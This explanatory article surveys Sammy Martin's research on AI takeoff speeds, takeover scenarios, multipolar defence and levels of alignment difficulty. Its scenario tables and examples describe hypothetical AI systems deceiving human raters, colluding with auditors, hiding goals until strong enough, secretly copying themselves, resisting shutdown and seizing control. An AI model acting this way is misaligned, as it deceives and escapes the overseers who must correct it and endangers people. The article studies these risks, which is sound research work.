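# Sammy Martin on AI takeoff, takeover scenarios and the difficulty of alignment

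## Sammy Martin's career and his case for fast but continuous AI progress

Sammy Martin is a researcher who studies catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. He posts essays under the initials SDM on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where researchers argue about AI risk. In many of these essays, he breaks a broad dispute, such as whether AI will improve abruptly or how hard it will be to control, into variables that people can disagree about one at a time.

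Martin has a first-class degree in physics and philosophy from Durham University and a master's in artificial intelligence from the University of Edinburgh, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. He joined the charity in 2025 and is the senior researcher on its global catastrophic risks team, where he looks for projects in AI safety and international security that donors could fund. Before that he forecast AI risks at the Transformative Futures Institute, held a fellowship on AI misuse, and studied conflict involving AI systems at the Center on Long-Term Risk. His forum biography also lists graduate research at King's College, AI governance work with Polaris Ventures, and the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, which produced some of the work discussed below.

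Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Many writers expect recursive self-improvement to drive takeoff, with AI systems helping to develop better ones, which then contribute more.

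### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

In February 2020 Martin wrote an essay distinguishing two claims that people often conflated, that progress towards AGI will be fast and that it will be discontinuous. He calls progress continuous if it follows one growth trend, however steep, and discontinuous if AI's capability, or its rate of growth, suddenly departs from the earlier trend. For example, world economic output over the last 10,000 years roughly fits a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. On that reading the industrial revolution is part of the trend, even though it looks sudden on a scale of millennia.

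The philosopher William MacAskill had recently suggested that the argument for worrying about AI had changed while its conclusion had stayed the same. In the older argument, from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a single "seed" AI rewrites itself and far surpasses humans. In the newer one, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, many slightly misaligned systems gradually accumulate power. If the two arguments had nothing in common, perhaps nobody had understood the problem in the first place.

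Martin thought the break from the older argument was smaller than it looked. That argument shows that an AI above human level in every relevant respect would improve itself very quickly, and Christiano agrees. The disagreement is about the period before then. Christiano expects AI that speeds up AI research slightly, then AI that speeds it up a good deal, and only then AI that speeds it up enormously. Recursive self-improvement therefore gives no reason on its own to expect a jump. A jump would require a threshold below which an AI's attempts to improve AI stop after a few gains, and above which each gain makes the next one possible.

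To judge whether AI has such a threshold, Martin began with other technologies. Guns improved through many small inventions from the arquebus to the rifle, and although the pace rose sharply in the industrial revolution, the path was roughly continuous. Powered flight arrived abruptly, partly because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons also arrived abruptly, because a chain reaction does not happen until all the pieces are in place. Such jumps can be very large. In *Continuity of progress*, a collection of historical case studies, AI Impacts found at least three before 1929 in the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic, each equal to more than a thousand years of earlier progress. Martin reasoned that AI attracts far too much money and effort to resemble early flight, so anyone who expects a jump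 needs a reason to think AI resembles nuclear weapons.

One of the two arguments MIRI's researchers gave for a discontinuity was human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans share most of their DNA, yet only humans build cities, which suggests that a small change carried our ancestors over a threshold of generality. Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for fitness in a chimpanzee's life, where skill in technology or science helps little, and that the gains came quickly once selection pressures shifted towards those skills. AI developers aim at usefulness all along, so they should pick up the intermediate gains that evolution passed over. Martin found this persuasive as a rebuttal. He was less convinced by Christiano's further claim that evolution shows AI progress will be gradual, because evolution shows only that a gradual path to intelligence exists, and engineers may find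 a shorter one.

The other reason concerned the nature of intelligence. Rob Bensinger of MIRI offered a deliberately unfair caricature: two people who know no nuclear physics argue about how powerful an atomic bomb might be, one of them picturing improved TNT and the other a small sun. To make the question less of a clash of pictures, Martin borrowed a list of missing abilities from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among them human-like language comprehension, cumulative learning and the management of one's own mental activity. Christiano would expect an AI with all but one of these to be fairly capable, and MIRI would expect it to be far weaker than an AI with the full set. Martin leaned towards Christiano, while admitting that he did not know how much weight his intuition deserved. (The idea of a threshold later returned in Nate Soares's "sharp left turn", a hypothesis about alignment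 methods suddenly failing.)

The choice of alignment method depends partly on whether progress is continuous. In some proposals, weaker AI systems supervise slightly stronger ones, step by step. This could work even in a very fast takeoff if the steps stay small, but a large enough jump would leave the supervisor too far behind to supervise. Even with continuous progress, one project could still dominate. Martin noted that if innovation speeds up enough, a six-month lead could give as large an advantage as a lead of decades did during the industrial revolution.

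One reader objected that whether change looks continuous depends on the timescale, since everything looks smooth on a short enough scale and all of human history looks like a jump on a long enough one. Martin conceded that the term is a vague, high-level description, but he defended it as useful for prediction because people can ask in advance whether existing trends will continue.

### The model of June 2020

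Four months later, in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, Martin put the distinction into an equation. He took it from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence I increases equals the optimisation power O that goes into improving it, divided by its recalcitrance R, meaning its resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O/R

If people apply a constant effort c and intelligence, with computing speed as a stand-in, still grows exponentially, then recalcitrance must fall as intelligence rises, R = 1/I, which gives dI/dt = cI. If the system also works on improving itself, optimisation power becomes c + I, and the equation becomes dI/dt = cI + I². The squared term makes intelligence reach infinity at a finite time, which exponential growth never does.

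In Bostrom's scenario the squared term switches on when AGI arrives. Martin replaced the switch with a dimmer:

dI/dt = cI + s·f(I)·I², where f(I) = 1/(1 + e^(−d(I − I_AGI)))

The function f(I) is a logistic curve, the S-shape that many technologies follow as they go from not working to working. It runs from 0, where the system contributes nothing to its own improvement, to 1, where all its intelligence goes into improving itself. The midpoint of the curve is I_AGI, the level of intelligence that counts as AGI. The parameter d sets how steep the curve is. When d is low, self-improvement phases in gradually, and as d goes to infinity, the curve turns into Bostrom's step. The parameter s sets how powerful self-improvement is once it works, so suddenness and speed can vary independently.

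Dividing by I gives the proportional growth rate, c + s·f(I)·I. With c = 1, s = 5 and I_AGI = 3, the rate changes as follows.

| Intelligence I | Growth rate, gradual (d = 1) | Growth rate, step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1 |
| 3 (AGI) | 8.5 | jumps from 1 to 16 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 21 |

At I = 2, two thirds of the way to AGI, the gradual world is already growing nearly four times as fast as the step world, where growth is still normal. Past the AGI threshold, the step world grows faster.

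Martin then converted such runs into economic terms by assuming that the model's growth is the growth of the world economy, which doubles about every 23 years without self-improvement. He called this assumption irresponsible. His gradual scenario had successive doublings of 9, 4 and about 1 years. His step scenario had two doublings of 23 years and then one of about a year, with no intermediate doubling. The gradual run met Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Martin said that these were only the second settings he had tried.

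In the equation above, the second doubling takes about 14 years rather than 23, because the step falls in the middle of it, at I = 3 on the way from 2 to 4. The figure of 23 matches the growth rate at the start of that doubling. The step run still drops from 14 years to less than one with nothing in between, so the contrast remains, but it is less stark than in Martin's numbers.

The second lesson Martin drew from his graphs, which Christiano had also drawn, is that AI changes the world sooner if progress is continuous. With the settings in the table, the gradual run reaches AGI after about 13 years on his economic scale and the step run after about 36. Very little of this is a finding, because the gradual run has to arrive first. A logistic curve is above zero everywhere, so at every level below AGI the gradual world gets some help from AI, while the step world gets none. Part of the gap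 also comes from the gradual world's higher starting growth rate of 1.6. If c is lowered to about 0.4 so that both worlds start at the same observed rate, the gradual run takes about 18 years, still half as long as the step run.

The assumption that AGI is at the same value of I in both worlds is more fragile. Someone who believes in a threshold may also believe that it is close, because today's systems lack a single component and will work once they have it. If the step is at I = 1.4 instead of 3, it comes before the gradual run reaches AGI. The model shows what follows from a given threshold, but not where the threshold is.

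### What the equation leaves out

A reader of the post thought the two camps mainly disagreed about locality, meaning whether takeoff happens inside one project that pulls away from everyone else or across the world at once. The reader doubted that they disagreed about suddenness at all. Martin replied that the disagreement about suddenness largely produces the one about locality. MIRI expected one system to pull ahead because it expected self-improvement to be all-or-nothing and to depend on a few key insights. But Martin conceded that a project could leave the rest behind without any break in the trend if progress were steep enough for a lead of a few months to be decisive, and most of his own continuous runs were steep. He suspected that people also disagreed, perhaps by orders of magnitude, about s, the power of self-improvement once it works.

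A deeper difficulty is the assumption that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom's example was Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips. Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, points out that the industry was also putting more and more resources into chips, so rising effort may explain what looks like falling recalcitrance. Hoffman shows that if recalcitrance stays constant, an AI working on itself grows exponentially but never explodes. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, let recalcitrance rise in step with intelligence, as it would if a system made the easiest improvements first. Growth then eventually slows to a constant amount per year. Benthall did not regard this as decisive against an intelligence explosion, and it isn't, but it shows how much the prediction of an explosion depends on recalcitrance,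 which has not been measured.

Martin later acknowledged that his model did not cover the case in which improvements become harder and harder to find, and he proposed dividing f(I) by I to represent it. The squared term then becomes linear, and growth levels off at a new exponential rate of c + s. With the settings above, the economy would end up doubling a little faster than every four years, a drastic change but not runaway growth. When a reader raised physical limits, Martin agreed that the model also omits these and that the curve could go vertical only for a while.

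More recent work replaces Bostrom's recalcitrance with quantities that economists have tried to measure. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the usual version, in which doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the number of AI researchers that a given stock of computers can run. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how much researchers duplicate one another's work and how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

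Ord adds a constraint that Martin's equation lacks. Each round of improvement takes time, because the next system has to be designed, trained and tested. If every round takes the same amount of time, capability cannot reach infinity by any date, no matter how large each improvement is. The steepest part of Martin's curves, where doublings take less and less time, therefore requires each generation of AI to arrive much faster than the last.

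### From a curve to a map

By September 2021 Martin had stopped trying to model the dispute with a single curve. He and Eth wrote *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* as a chapter of the MTAIR project. David Manheim (2021) introduced the project in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* as an attempt to map the key hypotheses in debates about catastrophic AI risk and turn the map into software. Each box in the diagram is a question, and each arrow means that the answer to one question changes the odds on another. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, a summary report that Martin co-wrote (Clarke, Cottier, Englander and colleagues, 2022), describes the first version of the software, which lets users enter their own probabilities.

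The chapter separates discontinuities from intelligence explosions, which the 2020 equation had combined, because either can happen without the other. It defines a discontinuity as a jump in capability around human level that isn't caused by self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop that makes progress nearly vertical over a large range, possibly after a period of slower growth.

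The possible causes of a discontinuity depend on whether hardware or software is the last ingredient to arrive. If it is hardware, a jump depends on whether an AI with slightly too little computing power is much worse than the finished system or almost as good. If it is software, a jump could happen because few breakthroughs remain, so that each is a large share of the whole, or because the last piece is a "missing gear", without which the rest works poorly. The authors' example of a missing gear is the final step in copying a human brain into a computer, since a copy that is 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of the ability. They define "few" as at most two new paradigms and nine lesser breakthroughs, compared with roughly three paradigms in the history of AI so far. Spare hardware does not cause a jump in this scheme, but it magnifies one that happens for another reason.

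An intelligence explosion through software needs three conditions. Improvements must not become steeply harder to find, intelligence must have no ceiling just above the human level, and progress must be limited mainly by intelligence, not by physical processes that can't be sped up. An explosion could also happen through hardware, with AI designing and building more chips, which run more AI. Benthall's objection concerns the first condition and Ord's is close to the third, so the chapter covers both objections, which the equation did not.

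Two further questions are how fast the economy grows afterwards and whether many systems or only a few hold the new capability. The second is the locality objection, now treated as a separate question. A discontinuity makes it likely that only a few systems hold the capability, because somebody reaches it first. High fixed costs, secrecy between rivals and large returns to buying more hardware also make this likely, even when progress is smooth. Martin and Eth sort the known positions as follows, with the economist Robin Hanson as a third view and an unnamed sceptic as a fourth.

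| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Hyperbolic, with no significant doublings on the way | Hyperbolic, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles over years or longer |
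| Capability spread over many systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The paper acknowledges that the weakest part of its argument is the diagram's treatment of intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as one quantity. It gives the hypothetical example of a language model whose accuracy on a test rises from 99% to 99.9%, exactly on trend, while the period it can plan for grows from a day to a year. The model's economic usefulness would then jump even though its test score had not.

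### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work bears most directly on whether self-improvement starts suddenly or gradually. Ord lists AI research tasks that people have already given to AI. Researchers used it in 2016 to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices. By 2026 it was helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought in March 2025, described companies using AI to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data, though the systems still struggled with longer and less well-defined tasks.

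That looks more like Martin's dimmer than Bostrom's switch. AI was contributing to its own development well before it could do the whole job, first on isolated problems and later in everyday research, which is evidence against the idea that self-improvement is all-or-nothing. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Ord calls these examples minor, and someone who believes in a threshold can reply that they are just the sort of gains that fizzle out below it. A list of tasks also can't show how much faster AI is improving because of them, which matters because Martin's equation is about the growth rate.

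*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that reaching AGI soon does not imply a jump afterwards, so even a forecast as aggressive as *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

The decisive period may also be hard to observe from outside. According to the same survey, proponents of rapid takeoff expect progress to accelerate inside AI laboratories before it has much effect on the wider economy, whereas gradualists generally expect the two to accelerate together. If the proponents of rapid takeoff are right, Christiano's four-year doubling of world output may never occur as a warning, even if capability inside the laboratories rises continuously.

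## How AI systems could take over

By 2021 there were many stories about how AI might take control. In some, a single machine outwits everyone within days, while in others companies and governments spend years handing over power. It was hard to tell which assumptions led to these differences. That September, Sam Clarke and Martin sorted seven of the best-known stories by their assumptions, warning that they might have misread some.

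"Distinguishing AI Takeover Scenarios" defines AI takeover as AI systems with goals undesirable to humans making the most consequential decisions about the future. Three variables are enough to distinguish the scenarios it covers: whether AI's abilities jump suddenly or grow step by step, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the systems come to be misaligned.

A system is outer misaligned if its training objective rewards the wrong thing, such as fewer reported crimes when people wanted fewer crimes. It is inner misaligned if it learns a different goal from the one it was trained for. For example, if gaining influence helps a system score well on many training tasks, training may produce a system that wants influence for its own sake. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who care about much else. Both failures can occur in a system that understands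 what people want. Clarke and Martin credit the researcher Richard Ngo with the point that a superintelligent system would probably know this very well and not care.

### The seven scenarios

| Scenario | Speed | Systems | Misalignment | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (Bostrom, Yudkowsky) | Sudden | One | Outer or inner | A system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes over before anyone can respond. |
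| Flash economy (Andrew Critch) | Sudden | Many | Outer | Several systems become superintelligent within months, run whole industries and divide up the Earth. After a year or so of plenty, nobody can stop them, and production uses up the land, water and oxygen that people need. |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Outer | AI runs companies, policing and logistics, and pursues measurable targets. People lose influence bit by bit, with no moment at which they lose control. |
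| "Another (outer) alignment failure story" (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Outer | Systems learn to make the world look good to human judges. People patch each deception until the systems seize the sensors and kill or disempower everyone. |
| Production Web (Critch) | Gradual | Many | Outer | Systems maximise output without seeking human approval, and use up what people need to survive. |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Inner | Systems that want something else, such as not being shut down, obey until a war or disaster gives them an opening. |
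| Slow takeoff with a decisive lead (Kokotajlo) | Gradual | One | Outer or inner | AI spreads through the economy, but one system puts more into improving itself, pulls ahead and defeats all opposition. |

Critch's two scenarios differ almost entirely in speed. In both, many systems successfully pursue production, and people die because of what production consumes. The Production Web takes longer, which leaves more time for better alignment methods or regulation. The extra time also makes the story harder to believe, since people would have to carry on for years while it becomes obvious that they are losing control.

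The Production Web, the first part of "What failure looks like" and "Another (outer) alignment failure story" match on all three variables. Each is gradual, involves many systems and starts with a bad training objective. To tell them apart, Clarke and Martin treated outer misalignment as a matter of degree. They compared the objective to a window through which the system sees the world, made up of human feedback and statistics such as unemployment. Training produces systems that make the view through the window look good.

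In the first part of "What failure looks like", the window is so large that it is hard to fake the view, and the world keeps looking fairly good even as people lose influence. Clarke and Martin put the chance that the systems leave some humans alone at perhaps 50%. In "Another (outer) alignment failure story", the window is smaller, so less capable systems can fake the view. People sooner lose the ability to regain control, and extinction is more likely. In the Production Web, systems can start using up water and oxygen as soon as nobody can stop them. A smaller window also means more "warning shots", accidents that reveal the danger before it is too late, such as a factory colluding with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist.

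The point of no return comes even earlier with inner misalignment, because the systems don't have to keep anything looking good. For a brain in a box, the kind of misalignment may hardly matter, since either kind of system would start by seizing power. The one difference the authors suggested is that people might be able to bargain with an outer-misaligned system early on by threatening a goal they could understand.

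Kokotajlo's scenario raises the question of how one project could win in a world full of powerful AI. Martin had argued in 2020 that a short lead could be decisive if progress is fast enough. But if everything speeds up equally, including how fast rivals catch up, a one-year lead becomes as hard to get as a lead of many decades today. Martin expected something in between, because AI research should speed up more than the spread of its results, which depends on human institutions.

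Martin was also unsure how large a lead a project would need. Economic reasoning suggests it would need a large share of the world's output or computing power but, judging from history, it might need much less. His example was Hitler, who had a tiny share of the world's resources in 1920 and controlled a sizeable share within about twenty years.

Clarke and Martin also listed variables that they did not use to sort the scenarios. Agency is the extent to which a system makes and carries out its own long-term plans, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. Neither separates the scenarios, because all seven involve highly agentic and general systems. The similarity of the systems and their ability to cooperate could matter more. If many systems learn similar goals or cooperate well, they can pool their abilities and take control even if each is weaker than a system would need to be to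 do so alone.

Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett had surveyed leading researchers in AI safety and governance about which scenario would be responsible if AI caused an existential catastrophe. On average, respondents gave 16% to a brain in a box, 18% to the first part of "What failure looks like", 16% to the second part, 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to other scenarios. As a group, they had no clear favourite. Some of the other scenarios were variations on the first three, so Martin estimated that his and Clarke's classification covered between 50% and 75% of the total, probably closer to 50%. The percentages are relative likelihoods and do not measure how likely a catastrophe is.

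### What each story has to assume

Nine days later Martin published a follow-up, written with Clarke's help, about what else would have to be true for each story to happen. A sudden takeover happens too fast for anyone to stop the AI. A gradual takeover gives people years to respond, so the story needs a reason why they respond badly. Martin compared the stories on four conditions: the crucial decisions that companies and governments get wrong, the competitive pressure to keep deploying AI, the abilities an AI needs to take over, and how easily people can correct it.

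The abilities an AI needs to take over depend on what it already controls. A brain in a box controls nothing at first, so it would probably have to be very good at persuading people or breaking into computers. Systems that already run factories and drones would be in a much stronger position to fight. In the first part of "What failure looks like", AI systems don't need the ability to seize power, because people give them power.

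Martin offered two analogies for whether people would keep deploying AI after a series of accidents. Continuing to deploy it could be as unrealistic as a history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war from the start. But refusing to take shortcuts with something so useful could be as unrealistic as a history in which the world stopped industrialising in the 1960s, at the first plausible evidence of climate change. The nuclear analogy fits best if a smaller disaster has already happened, harm follows quickly from a bad decision and everyone knows beforehand that deployment would be catastrophic. The climate analogy fits better if profits come early, while most of the damage comes later and falls on other people.

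The two articles appear to give conflicting accounts of competitive pressure in "Another (outer) alignment failure story". According to the first, the pressure has to be stronger than in "What failure looks like", because people ignore more warnings. According to the second, it is weaker, because people put more effort into fixing the systems. Both can be right if pressure to deploy AI is distinct from pressure to neglect repairs, but then the classification needs another variable.

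Martin calls the fourth condition "hackability". Alignment is hackable if people can correct misbehaviour as it appears, by improving oversight or adjusting the rewards used in training, until the system does what they want. They have to notice the problem and find a fix that works. In a sudden takeover there is no time for either, so hackability makes no difference.

Martin thought a gradual takeover was most dangerous if alignment was partly hackable, meaning that patches work on weaker systems but fail on stronger ones. The early success would give people the confidence to hand over more power before the patches stopped working. If alignment is fully hackable, people can patch their way to safe AI. If it isn't hackable at all, he hoped that early accidents nobody could fix would persuade people to slow down. Martin saw a strong case that AI was heading for the partly hackable scenario,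 because the best workable method at the time was to train systems to make the world look good to human judges.

The hopeful argument about unhackable AI is weaker than it looks because, as Martin acknowledged in a comment on the first article, patches that fail to correct a system's goals may teach it to hide them. The AI systems running and auditing the factory might both realise that someone would eventually discover their collusion, and wait until they were much more capable. There would then be few warning shots, and the worst case would look like success. Accidents that do happen could also do more harm than good by damaging the institutions and trust needed to respond.

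Martin turned this last possibility into a new scenario, in which AI advisers mislead governments and autonomous weapons attack cities until society is too weak to stop a fairly unimpressive takeover. In another scenario, military AI systems represent their countries' goals well but misjudge one another's strength, and commit to wars their operators cannot call off.

### The boundary with peaceful coexistence

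One reader objected that sorting only the bad outcomes makes them look more distinct from the good ones than they are. The reader argued that a flash economy differs only by degree from a world where AI systems compete and cooperate with people in an ordinary economy, where the way to gain resources is to provide something others will pay for. The reader added that people had also feared Standard Oil, IBM and other dominant companies would own everything, and that competition had usually prevented it.

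The authors expected most futures to fall into two groups, because people either keep control or lose more and more of it. They conceded that the boundary is blurred, since modern civilisation might even continue in the first part of "What failure looks like". They thought monopolies were a poor comparison because a world of power-seeking AI would have a specific reason to keep getting worse. They agreed that the world the reader described was possible if alignment is hackable enough for people to punish bad behaviour by withholding resources. The two sides therefore mostly disagreed about hackability. The claim that there are two groups of outcomes also depends on hackability, because a partial loss of control need not grow if people can still correct systems that have become powerful.

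Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of such risks, doubted that the scenario in "What failure looks like" would lead to extinction, because AI systems would have different interests and keep one another in check. He argued that if a company run by AI consumed so much oxygen that people suffered, an AI journalist would have a reason to report it and an AI policymaker would have a reason to act. He also expected gradual deployment to leave time to ban dangerous uses, but accepted that AI-led groups far stronger than everyone else would still be dangerous.

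But rivalry among AI systems isn't enough to protect people. Martin had described a version of the Production Web in which the systems cheat one another until they go to war, killing humans as a side effect. Barten's argument depends on at least some of the systems caring about people. Barten thought they would, because people would have put them in their positions for that purpose, but whether AI systems will serve the purposes people give them is much of what is in dispute.

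### Defence when many actors have powerful AI

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), Martin and Barten considered whether AI systems that reliably followed their owners' intentions could protect everyone from those that didn't.

The article considers two kinds of attack. One resembles the second part of "What failure looks like", with an AI hiding its goals while it gains control of factories and military systems. The other is a "blitz", during development or soon afterwards, by an AI that is superhuman at some things, such as hacking, but not at everything. Martin and Barten argued, contrary to other writers, that a misaligned AI might take such a gamble, because an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may prefer a small chance of success to none. It may also be overconfident, or want something well short of world domination.

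Defenders would use several imperfect layers of protection, so that one catches what another misses. The article calls the main limit on this approach the "single domain theorem": if an attacker can win in any one domain that is sufficient for takeover, the defence fails. This is true by definition, but it shows that defenders need to know which domains are sufficient. Three independent layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a thousand, if every attack has to pass through all three. But if an attacker can choose among six domains, each with an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is only about 53%.

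*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* gives these ratings for six domains, which its authors call speculative.

| Domain | Current balance | How AI could help defenders | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Rapid detection, vaccines that spread by themselves | Whether detection can keep pace with new pathogens |
| Computer security | Moderately favours attack | Mathematical proofs that software is secure, automatic patching | How far such proofs scale and how fast defenders adopt them |
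| Mass information | Unclear, may favour attack | Checking claims, detecting manipulation | Whether truth tends to prevail |
| Persuading individuals | Unclear | AI advisers that spot manipulation | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical attack | Depends on the context | Surveillance, stronger infrastructure | New weapons and speed of response |
| Economic footholds | Uncertain | Putting aligned AI into key industries first | How large a foothold a takeover needs |

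None of the six clearly favours defence. Defenders have legal access to money and staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, but they also have to obey the law, while a hostile AI can break into servers, spend stolen money and blackmail people. Defensive AI could take the role of a security company, a police force, an army, a secret service or a government. A police AI could act only on its own state's territory and only after a crime, so it could not stop an AI that took over by legal persuasion. An army could act abroad, but it might start a war. Looser laws would help defenders but could themselves threaten citizens.

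Some owners may also want their AI to take over, perhaps because they think it would run the world better. The attacker could then be an AI that does exactly what its owner intends. None of the seven scenarios from 2021 covers this possibility. The authors concluded that an existential threat could remain even if alignment were technically solved, because it is uncertain whether attack or defence would have the advantage.

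They still recommended layered defence, which combines protection for each domain with AI safety measures, policy, and tools that help people make decisions in a crisis. In their invented example, a logistics AI passes its alignment tests, then secretly copies itself into auxiliary systems and gains low-level access to the control systems of partner warehouses. Network monitoring detects the unusual traffic, and people isolate the AI in time. The second layer makes up for the failure of the first, but this depends on the AI leaving traces before it is strong enough to win. They also had doubts about parts of the plan, because established fields already work on most of these domains and aligned AI can occupy only the legal parts of the economy.

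The number of actors with such AI may matter as much as the defences. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd thought humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligent systems controlled by a few governments, but doubted that this could last indefinitely.

A forum post on the same problem argued that defenders must control enough resources to defeat any weapon that could be built from the rest. For example, a hostile AI that escaped into space might build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, while an AI working for a police force or an army might have no mandate to follow it there. A reader replied that such a structure would be fragile and that defenders on Earth could destroy it with a projectile, using few resources. The author tended to agree, but thought an AI further out in space could still gather enough resources to win.

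## The ten levels of alignment difficulty

In the 2021 takeover scenarios, much depended on whether people could correct an AI's misbehaviour as it appeared. In July 2023 Martin turned that question into a scale. He took the idea from Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, who had posted a diagram of how hard alignment might be. Its five labels were trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP (a famous problem in theoretical computer science) and impossible.

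Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* had divided the same range into three scenarios earlier that year. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are mostly sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves, so they must not build one.

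Olah's labels mix two kinds of difficulty: the amount of work a problem takes and whether it needs a new idea. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a forum post from early 2026, uses AI models to estimate the work behind each label. It estimates about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for making steam engines safe, about 3.5 million for the Apollo programme and the rocketry that led up to it, and very roughly 6,000 to 60,000 for P versus NP. By these estimates, P versus NP needs far less work than Apollo, and it is further along the scale only because it may need an idea that more funding wouldn't produce.

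In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Martin (2023) asked which technique would be enough to align transformative AI. Each level is a possible world in which a given technique is enough and those from earlier levels are not.

| Level | Technique that would be enough | How AI behaves in that world | Main source of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alignment by default: nothing special | Even superhuman systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions, provided nobody trains them towards plainly bad goals | Misuse and reckless choice of goals |
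| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a system's answers, and training favours what they rate highly | Systems become honest and obedient if people give careful feedback in a wide range of situations | Developers train systems to pursue crude targets, as in the Production Web |
| 3 | Constitutional AI: a model imitates human raters, guided by written principles | Systems go wrong in unusual cases that human raters miss, until AI raters cover them | As at level 2 |
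| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone | Systems learn to produce whatever human raters would approve of, but better-than-human checking cures this | Answers that only look right |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance: AI also helps to invent better ways of checking | As at level 4, but people can't devise good enough checks without help | As at level 4 |
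| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability: overseers also inspect a system's internal workings | Systems can pass any test of behaviour while pursuing another goal, but their internal processes give them away | Deception that doesn't show in behaviour |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems: researchers provoke misbehaviour in a contained AI to learn its causes | Systems alter their internal processes to evade inspection, but people can still contain them | Deception that evades inspection too |
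| 8 | Theory: researchers work out in advance how AI will generalise from its training | Systems suddenly become superintelligent, and earlier techniques stop working | Nobody can contain such a system or experiment on it safely |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning, the training of large neural networks | No change to deep learning makes it safe | As at level 8 |
| 10 | None | Nobody can align a superintelligent system, even in principle | Building one at all |

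Scalable oversight, as Anthropic describes it, aims to turn a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount of good AI supervision. Interpretability means reverse-engineering a neural network into steps that people can follow, as a programmer might do with unknown software. One proposal at level 6 is to penalise a system for internal signs of deception, such as using too much computation on a simple question.

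Strictly, the levels describe transformative AI, not the systems of 2023. But Martin thought more sophisticated systems would probably be harder to align, so the level needed could rise from one model to the next. He guessed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, needed something between levels 2 and 3, which was about what developers were using. Its successor might need level 5. On this view, the task is to keep alignment techniques ahead of what the newest systems require.

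### When good behaviour stops being evidence

After level 3, a good record under human feedback no longer shows that a system has good goals. Martin took this assumption from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Human raters make mistakes, so an honest system loses marks whenever its correct answer looks wrong to them. A system that predicts what the raters will approve of avoids this. So if a system understands its situation and gets perfect scores, it has probably learned to model the raters rather than to do what they intended.

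Martin thought some tests of behaviour could still be useful despite this. In a footnote to *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, he read Cotra as arguing that human-level checking would fail but that better checking might still eliminate deception. Levels 4 and 5 describe worlds where better checking does eliminate it.

Martin returned to the scale in September 2024 with *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, which divides levels 4 to 7 by how thoroughly an AI hides what it is doing. The categories come from Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk.

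At levels 4 and 5 the AI "plays the training game", meaning it tries to get a high score in the short term and behaves well wherever it expects someone to check. In the article's example, an assistant called Helper is superhumanly good at forecasting and normally truthful. A user asks whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit. The true answer is yes, but it goes against the biases of the overseer who scores Helper's answers, and no human expert can yet verify it. Helper says no. The lie will be exposed once the policy takes effect, but Helper's answer will already have been scored.

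Deceptive alignment, at level 6, means behaving well in training and testing in order to pursue a different, long-term goal. A system called Planner produces excellent factory schedules while looking for weaknesses in the factory's network that would let it gain more computing power. It passes up small gains and waits until it is certain of success. Planner would answer the budget question truthfully, since people would eventually stop trusting it if it lied. A test that exposes Helper would therefore make Planner look safe, and overseers would have to examine its internal processes instead. Anthropic had made a similar point that if models pass even very hard tests, alignment could be either very easy or extremely hard, and interpretability might be the only way to tell which.

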